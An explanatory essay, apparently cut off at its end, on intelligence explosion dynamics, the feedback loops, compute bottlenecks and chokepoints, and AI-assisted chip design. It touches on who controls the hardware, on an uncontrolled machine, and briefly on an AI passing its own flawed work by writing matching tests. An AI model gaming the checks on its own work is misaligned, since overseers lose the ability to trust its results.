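# Could an intelligence explosion stay inside the AI and chip industries, and who controls the bottlenecks?

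## Intelligence explosions and the industries that make AI

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, so that years of advances take months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, leaving implicit only that the better machines would design better ones in turn. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*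 (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes that sentence in full, but many later writers omit the proviso, and so leave out the question of who is in charge.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion need not follow, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Ideas may get harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much research. Progress then slows down even though each generation is better than the last. Economists express this balance as the returns to research, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The process may also run short of something that smarter AI does not supply by itself, such as chips or data.

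The definition at the head of this section follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The question is a practical one because, the paper reports, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Equations can produce this result, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. The looser definition is more useful for asking who could direct or stop an explosion, because an acceleration that levelled off after a thousandfold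 gain would not meet the strict definition but would still leave governments with months to act when they had counted on years.

Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles in two years, and AI running on those computers then takes over the research that keeps speeds doubling. The AI researchers work twice as fast on machines that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite. Ord lists obstacles to this outcome: each doubling has needed more researchers and more capital than the last, physics limits computing speed, and new chips take time to manufacture however quickly they are designed. He calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below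 some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. For chips, manufacturing accounts for much of that minimum.

### From lithography machine to AI company

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's B200 is one, and it passes through many hands:

- **Lithography.** ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.
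- **Foundry.** TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell, uses those machines to make logic wafers, discs of silicon that each hold the computing part of many chips.
- **Memory.** A memory maker such as South Korea's SK Hynix stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy.
- **Advanced packaging.** TSMC joins processor and memory into a single unit, with a process called CoWoS.
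- **Chip design.** Nvidia, which owns no chip factory, draws up the design at the start and sells the product at the end.
- **Data centre.** An operator such as Microsoft installs the chips by the thousand and supplies them with power and cooling.
- **AI company.** A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models, uses the chips for experiments, for training and for serving customers.

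The division of labour has technical causes. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes design as mainly intellectual work on systems with billions of components, and fabrication as mainly physical work in plants that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. Few companies do both. Processors and memory need such different manufacturing processes that they cannot be made on the same piece of silicon, so someone has to package them together afterwards. The data centre's part of the work is also physical. Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 B200s in one rack, which gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, about the average electricity use of 120 American households.

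### Three feedback loops and three types of explosion

AI can improve its successors at many points along this chain. Ord's examples include new chipmaking tools, better chip designs, more efficient training and better software around a finished model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sorts the possibilities into three loops.

In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which produces better AI on the same chips. The central case is a frontier AI company whose models take over the work of its research and engineering staff. The company uses each new model to develop a better one.

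The *chip-technology loop* runs through the research departments of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and it doesn't require robots. AI works out how to make better chips, existing factories produce them, and these chips run more capable AI or more copies of it, which then does more chip research.

The *chip-production loop* does need robots. AI and robots build and operate chip factories, and in the full version they also mine and transport the raw materials. This increases the number of chips. The additional chips run more AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

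Davidson and colleagues expect automation to arrive in that order. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can train on records of their own workflows. Chip research requires physical experiments and depends on know-how that specialists, mostly outside the AI companies, pass from master to apprentice. Production comes last because it involves many kinds of manual work and robotics has advanced slowly. They admit that counting three loops is somewhat arbitrary. Chip technology could reasonably be counted as two, because a new chip design can often go to the foundry without delay, while an improved EUV machine has to be built and installed before it can print anything.

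They derive three types of explosion from the loops, which differ in what the acceleration depends on. Chip factories would keep expanding during a software-only explosion, but the acceleration would not depend on them.

| Type of explosion | Name in Davidson and colleagues | Whose work AI takes over | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Software | AI researchers and engineers | Training a new model (months) |
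| Software plus chip technology | AI-technology | The same, plus chip researchers and designers | Producing a stock of new chips (many months) |
| All three loops | Full-stack | The same, plus everyone who builds, supplies and runs chip factories | Building a factory (years) |

One type can also follow another. A software-only explosion might stall, and the chip loops might later start a new acceleration. The likelihood of each type depends on the strength of the loops behind it, and each would give power to different groups.

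### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to compare a better algorithm with a bigger factory. This measure is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same capability with a quarter of the computing. The 1,000 chips can now do what 4,000 would have done under the old method, so effective compute has quadrupled. The company then replaces its chips with ones that are twice as fast, and later doubles the number of chips. Effective compute is now 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 times what it was. The fourfold gain is the kind that the software loop produces, the first doubling comes from chip technology, and the second comes from chip production.

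Davidson and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2025, effective compute had recently been growing roughly tenfold a year, from about 4.2 times more computing and 3 times better algorithms. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one jump the size of that from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the multiplication is a simplification, because it assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of computing in small and huge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Some apparent software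 progress may therefore have come from buying more chips, and it would not continue on a fixed stock of them. Epoch AI notes that the experiments were small and far from frontier scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is large, the software loop depends more on the chip industry than the multiplication implies.

### Three meanings of "confined"

Whether an explosion could stay confined to the AI and chip industries is three separate questions: where AI does the automated work, where the growth shows up, and who is in control. People often answer one and treat the others as settled.

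A frontier AI company could automate only its own research, then sell the resulting model to law firms, hospitals and drug companies. Output could then rise in every industry that buys the model, even though the automated research stays inside the company. It could also fail to rise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value in general. Because algorithms are easy to test, AI might get much better at improving them but gain little at tasks for which data are scarce. AI research would then accelerate without speeding up growth in the wider economy.

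The opposite combination is possible in the chip-production loop. Robots there might mine ore, build power stations and pour concrete for new factories, so automation would extend far into mining, energy and construction. If all of that work goes into making chips, though, AI chips are the only final product that multiplies, and households get no more houses or cars than before. Someone also has to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a single AI firm's growing revenue can finance more computing, and so faster progress, without much effect on the economy as a whole. In national statistics, such growth appears confined to the industry, but it still depends on customers outside it.

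Control can be separate from both the work and the growth. A frontier AI company may run its automated research in another firm's data centre. The work and the growth are then the AI company's, but the other firm can switch off the machines. The leading AI companies also don't hold all the hardware that matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points to a large amount of AI computing power that they are not using. Good's proviso also allows for a case in which the machine is not docile and no firm or state is in control.

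### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the input whose supply limits total output at a given time. Suppose that in one month the industry can make processors for 100 AI chips, memory for 80 and packaging for 60. It will finish 60 chips, and packaging is the bottleneck. If packaging capacity rises to 90, output rises only to 80, because memory has become the limit. A bottleneck limits output less when something else can replace the scarce input. Extra processors cannot replace memory, but a shortage of human programmers matters less once AI can write the code.

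A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or states control that they can withhold it from others, whether or not it is scarce. ASML, for example, is the only seller of EUV machines. Even in a year when it could deliver more of them than chipmakers had room to install, a foundry that it turned away could not buy them elsewhere, so EUV lithography would be a chokepoint without being the bottleneck. Electricity may be a bottleneck that holds up new data centres in many places at once, but it isn't a chokepoint where hundreds of companies generate it, because no single one can cut off the AI industry.

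A refusal also takes time to work, and the delay depends on where in the supply chain it occurs. A foundry that loses access to new EUV machines can keep making chips with the machines it has. An AI company that cannot buy more chips can keep running the software loop on its existing ones. A data centre operator, by contrast, can stop the work the same day.

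## Faster software on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a frontier AI company can't buy any more chips, and its models have taken over all the work of its researchers and engineers. An intelligence explosion starting from there would be the narrowest kind, because it would need nothing new from foundries or memory makers. The company would have plenty of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies currently employ thousands of human ones. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an AI as good as a human expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

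A workforce of that size would speed up progress as soon as it started work. The company might then get one large jump and slow down as its AI researchers used up the easy improvements, or progress might keep getting faster, with each improvement coming sooner than the last.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the quality of the software, so that S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much, and let E be research effort. By the definition of r, the returns to research, S doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles. Written as a speed, with c as a constant, this becomes:

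speed of improvement = c × E × S^(1 − 1/r)

As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to S, and the speed of improvement is proportional to S × S^(1 − 1/r). Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

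If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as the software improves. At exactly 1 the exponent is zero and growth is steady. Above 1, growth speeds up.

If r = 0.8, the exponent is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The last column of the table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.

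| r | Exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.19 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.6 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times form the series 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + …, which adds up to about 4.8. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 4.8 times as long as the first, or a little under two years. The doublings can't continue forever, because there is a limit to how much any algorithm can get out of a given chip. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. As software nears that limit, r falls below 1 and growth slows.

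Accelerating growth is thus one part of an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) compares it with the growth of the human population, which took 140 years to double from 1760, 60 years from 1900 and 40 years from 1960. That acceleration changed the world, even though the population could not grow without limit.

### How researchers estimate r

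Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning by comparing the pace of software improvement with the growth of research effort. They measured effort by the number of published papers, and had only an average rate of improvement for each field. For language models, for example, the computing needed to reach the same performance has fallen by roughly a factor of three each year. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields both extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

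Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research effort that doesn't rely on papers. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If computing counts for two thirds of research input, roughly its share of the research budget, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year. Those figures imply an r of about 0.96. Changing how research effort is counted therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

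Both measures have known faults, which could make estimates of r too low or too high. Counting one field's papers or one company's staff leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections used in language models, which owe much to computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, counting it would raise r. Chan and colleagues point out that computing grew quickly throughout the period. Some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on bigger training runs, as the Transformer's advantage over older networks seems to. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

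Estimates for other kinds of software vary just as widely. Forethought collects figures of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Leaving aside regulation and other human constraints, it gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the data hardly support a more definite estimate.

Using the central estimates averaged over the three fields, Chan and colleagues nonetheless calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, making progress ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation also uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the power to which research effort is raised in the equation. The derivation above sets this power at 1, so doubling the effort doubles the speed. Economists usually put it at 1 or less because researchers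 duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.4, which they call unrealistic, and they have more confidence in r than in its components. With the power set at 1 and r still about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This doesn't change the conclusion, which depends much more on Chan and colleagues' stated assumption that no shortage of computing or data slows progress.

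### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and on a fixed stock of chips the number of tests doesn't grow with the number of researchers. Progress therefore depends heavily on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, computing and labour are substitutes, and a company short of chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the stock of chips limits how much extra thinking can achieve.

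In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for a software-only explosion. If compute and research labor are substitutes, it still requires r above 1. If they are complements, improvements must become easier to find as software gets better, so much easier that a constant team of human researchers would also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

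They then estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. But frontier models were also growing, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

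I wouldn't be the only reader to come away unsure which number to believe.

The data are weak because the companies don't publish how much computing goes to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The evidence for substitutes is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 points to complements.

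Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case with an elasticity of 1, where extra thinking always helps but helps less when computing doesn't grow. If computing counts for two thirds of research input, the effective r is a third of the original. The central estimates then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, and the loop dies out. The 17-month calculation leaves out this reduction, which is a serious problem for it.

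A ceiling can still be high, however. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take 12 days. That is an intelligence explosion by any practical definition, even though the speed-up has a limit. The ceiling drops quickly as the elasticity falls. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 limits the speed-up to a factor of two.

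Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn more from each chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, observes that better algorithms have reduced the compute experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them over time. This helps if small experiments are enough, but not if researchers must test ideas close to the size of the best current model, because a more efficient algorithm improves the experiment and the frontier model by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

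### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough chips for every experiment, 20 million researchers might duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. The standard equation allows for some duplication, yet it still implies that enough researchers could double software quality in ten minutes. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, implement it and test it before anyone can build on the result.

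Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can absorb at a given time. Tools for dividing and recombining work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, whether an explosion happens still depends on whether r is above 1. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software being developed, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb further. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

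AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. No one has measured how quickly the ceiling rises, and it can't be inferred from historical estimates of r, because research workforces have never grown nearly this fast.

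### Training runs and equations that explode

Some work cannot be split up. A training run is a long sequence of computations, many of which depend on earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier runs can take three months or more. With three-month runs, a company that waits for a new model before each round of improvement gets only about four rounds a year.

If researchers halve the computing that a model needs, the company can train the model it had planned in six weeks instead of three months, or use the full three months to train a better one. Eth and Davidson argue that repeated gains like this could keep shortening the cycle. The company can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, without training a new one from scratch. It is unclear how far either method can go.

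Ord shows why the length of the cycle matters so much. He begins with continuous growth, in which the speed of improvement is some function f(S) of the current level, S. The time S takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(S) from the starting level upwards, which adds up the time each small gain takes. If f(S) is S raised to any power above 1, that time is finite. The derivation above uses this form, with a power of 2 − 1/r. If f(S) is S × log(S), the total is infinite. S then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is far faster than ordinary exponential growth, but it remains finite at every point in time. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, although the two always occur together in the usual model because of the formula it uses.

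The gap widens when improvement comes in separate generations, because growth can't reach infinity in finite time if each generation takes some minimum time. Ord proves that reaching infinity in finite time requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and S to grow without bound. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so S never reaches infinity in finite time, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^S. If the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and S reaches infinity even if each generation adds only 1/n.

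Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI companies can shrink generation times towards zero. He considers it plausible that growth speeds up while machines replace human labour, becomes exponential at a much faster rate once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally levels off. This weakens the most extreme interpretation of r above 1, which is growth to infinity, but control would remain a concern because a constant tenfold speed-up would still deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because it depends on how the process behaves at levels that no one has reached.

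### Tasks that resist automation

Everything so far has assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the work instantly, while people do the other 10% at their old speed and nothing can replace them. Research then goes at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. The tasks left to people therefore limit the acceleration, however much AI improves at the others.

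The reply is that fewer and fewer tasks need humans. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks from the remaining human tasks if automation advances quickly enough. The model behind that result includes hardware research as well as software research, so it doesn't settle whether growth could be explosive with a fixed stock of chips. There are no data on which tasks will resist automation longest. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. But models sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, and many people had expected that kind of judgement to be among the last skills automated.

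### Measurements from 2026

AI already does much of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but that by August it handled 26% of research and development work largely on its own. OpenAI says AI assists in practically all parts of the company, including training and evaluating future models, but this statement can't be converted into a comparable percentage.

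The share of work AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up progress, and how to convert one into the other is disputed. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that estimate as requiring research labour to go about 40 times faster, and guesses that about five times would be enough. This is the same dispute as the one over experiments, because labour has to speed up much more if the supply of chips holds it back.

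METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to whether the loop can sustain itself.

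Other evidence makes AI's research ability look less impressive. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment that resembles the software loop on a small scale. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, so software alone can achieve a great deal on fixed chips, at least at small scale. METR let six AI models try to improve on an advanced version, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% respectively. For comparison, a 1% gain costs roughly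 $2,500 in human labour. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures their prediction error on text they have not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply.

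This pattern might come from a feedback loop that had just passed its threshold, but it might also have other causes. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The flat stretch also leaves out real progress, because from 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's models improved mainly through training after pretraining. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Because computing also increased, the acceleration doesn't show what the same researchers, human or AI, would have achieved on the chips they already had.

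## AI that designs better chips

A company whose AI researchers are waiting for chips can assign some of those researchers to design better ones. This chip-technology loop would ease the computing shortage that may stall the software loop, but only as fast as factories can make the new chips.

The research behind a better chip is of five kinds, and AI has got much further with some than with others.

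| Research | What AI does today | How engineers check a result | What must happen before a data centre benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: which units a chip has and how data moves between them | Helps write and revise designs under engineers' direction | Simulation, then measurements on finished chips | Detailed design, manufacture and installation, about two years on a fast schedule |
| Circuits and layout: the logic, and its position on the silicon | Rewrites small circuits and places blocks | Logical checks of function, and slow design tools for speed and power | The remaining design work, then three to five months in the factory |
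| Verification: finding errors before manufacture | Writes tests and traces failures | Simulation, formal proof and finally the chip itself | Nothing extra, since better checking shortens design and prevents repeat manufacture |
| Process technology: the foundry's recipe for transistors and wires | Speeds up calculations and helps tune equipment | Test wafers | Months of changes inside the factory, then manufacture |
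| Machines and materials | Speeds up simulations | Prototypes and test wafers | Building and installing machines, then adjusting the process around them |

### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers first describe a chip in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Software converts the code into logic gates, and engineers arrange the gates and wires on the silicon. The company then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time at 18 to 36 months for the most advanced processes. It puts the cost of a 3-nanometre design at $600–650 million and attributes 50–70% of design costs to human labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, a start-up that wants to automate this labour, so it has a reason to stress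 the expense.

The foundry receives the design as a file. It makes a new set of masks, the plates whose patterns lithography machines copy onto silicon, and runs wafers through the equipment it already has. An average wafer takes about 12 weeks, and advanced processes take 14 to 20 weeks, according to 2021 industry figures cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026).

A new lithography machine takes much longer to have any effect. ASML has to build and test prototypes, manufacture the machine and install it at the foundry. The foundry must then readjust the steps before and after printing, because settings that suited the old patterns may spoil finer ones. Chip designers also have to redo their layouts to benefit from the new process. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect anyone in a hurry to start with designs that need no changes to the factory.

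Even if AI finished every design instantly, manufacturing would still take 14 to 20 weeks. That would limit companies to about three rounds of improvement a year if each design depended on measurements from the last chip. Companies could start several designs at once, but none of those designs could draw on lab tests of the others.

Better chips also take time to accumulate. New software can run on every installed chip at once, but a new design improves only the chips made after it. Suppose a company has 100 chips and receives five more each month. If the new ones are twice as fast, after a year it has the computing power of 220 old chips instead of 160, which is 38% more.

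### AlphaChip and the trouble with scoring a layout

The longest-running dispute over AI in chip design concerns a method that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021 and later named AlphaChip. It places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Once all the blocks are placed, a conventional program arranges the smaller parts and scores the layout on estimated wire length, density of parts and wiring congestion. AlphaChip learns by trial and error to produce layouts with better scores. Google first trains it on blocks from older chips, a stage called pre-training. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours, where people take weeks or months, and that its layouts equal or surpass human work.

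*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) argued that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old algorithm that tries random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones as it runs. Markov relied partly on a test by researchers at the University of California, San Diego.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the method, which they had helped to create, in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego test had skipped pre-training, used one-twentieth as many processes to collect training data, stopped training too early and tried the method on circuits for outdated manufacturing technology. They added that Markov held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* had investigated the complaints and upheld the paper. Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its TPU, 15 in the next and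 25 in the third.

The San Diego group then reran the comparison with most of these objections in mind. In the revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) started from Google's pre-trained model, trained for longer, added 7-nanometre circuits and used about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before. Simulated annealing got a better score in six of nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip came closer to the timing targets in six. On the large designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one processor design, AlphaChip needed about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial tool fewer than three.

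Google's main evidence is that AlphaChip beat Google's own engineers on chips that outsiders can't examine. In an unpublished blind test in 2020, AlphaChip also beat two commercial tools, by 13 layouts to 4 and 15 to 1, with some ties. The San Diego group instead used public circuits and a stronger version of the old algorithm. The older methods are ahead on the evidence that outsiders can check. Google's growing use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts were fit for an expensive product, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse.

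The retest also exposed a difficulty for any AI that learns to design layouts. Among AlphaChip's better layouts for one circuit, the quick score hardly predicted which would be fastest once finished. Its rank correlation with two measures of timing was 0.05 and 0.09, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that a layout's real quality becomes known only after later design stages, whose results are unavailable during training. AI that writes software can often run its code and learn within seconds whether it works, but reliable feedback on a layout is slow to obtain.

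### Checked circuits and advertised speed-ups

AI has an easier task when a circuit is small enough to check thoroughly. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, the main operation in AI. After checks confirmed that the circuit still computed the right answers, Google included the change in the design of a forthcoming TPU. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Neither announcement gives the area or power that the circuit saved, so outsiders can't tell how much the change was worth.

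Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell software for designing chips, and all three now offer AI agents that do parts of the work. Wang collects their claims. Cadence advertises up to 10 times higher productivity in selected design and verification tasks, and says one validation job fell from five weeks to under a day. Synopsys advertises reaching validated RTL code up to 50 times faster. These figures are the vendors' own best cases. They use different baselines and different standards for finished work, and none measures the time saved on a whole chip.

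If writing the design takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes that part 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.23 times as fast. Wang also divides a chip project into illustrative shares: 50% for design and verification, 20% for integration and physical checks, 20% for manufacturing and 10% for testing the finished chips. If AI reduced the first 70% to nothing, the project would still go only 3.3 times as fast, because manufacturing and testing would take as long as before.

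Verification may therefore be worth more than faster design. A programmer can fix a bug the same afternoon, but an error in a finished chip can require new masks and another three to five months in the factory. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. AI that found more errors before tape-out would save whole rounds of manufacturing. But AI could also miss errors in a new way, by misreading the specification and then writing both a faulty circuit and a test with the same mistake, so that the circuit passes. Wang recommends that the AI proposing a change be unable to alter the tests engineers use to decide whether to accept it.

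Investors are betting on much larger savings. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who co-created AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, less than two months after its launch, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. Nvidia's venture capital arm was among the investors. The valuation reflects investors' hopes for Ricursive and isn't evidence of a faster or better chip.

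### A chip designed with its owner's models

OpenAI comes closest to a feedback loop inside one company, in which AI models help design the chips that run them. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models. They said OpenAI's models had sped up the chip's development, which took nine months.

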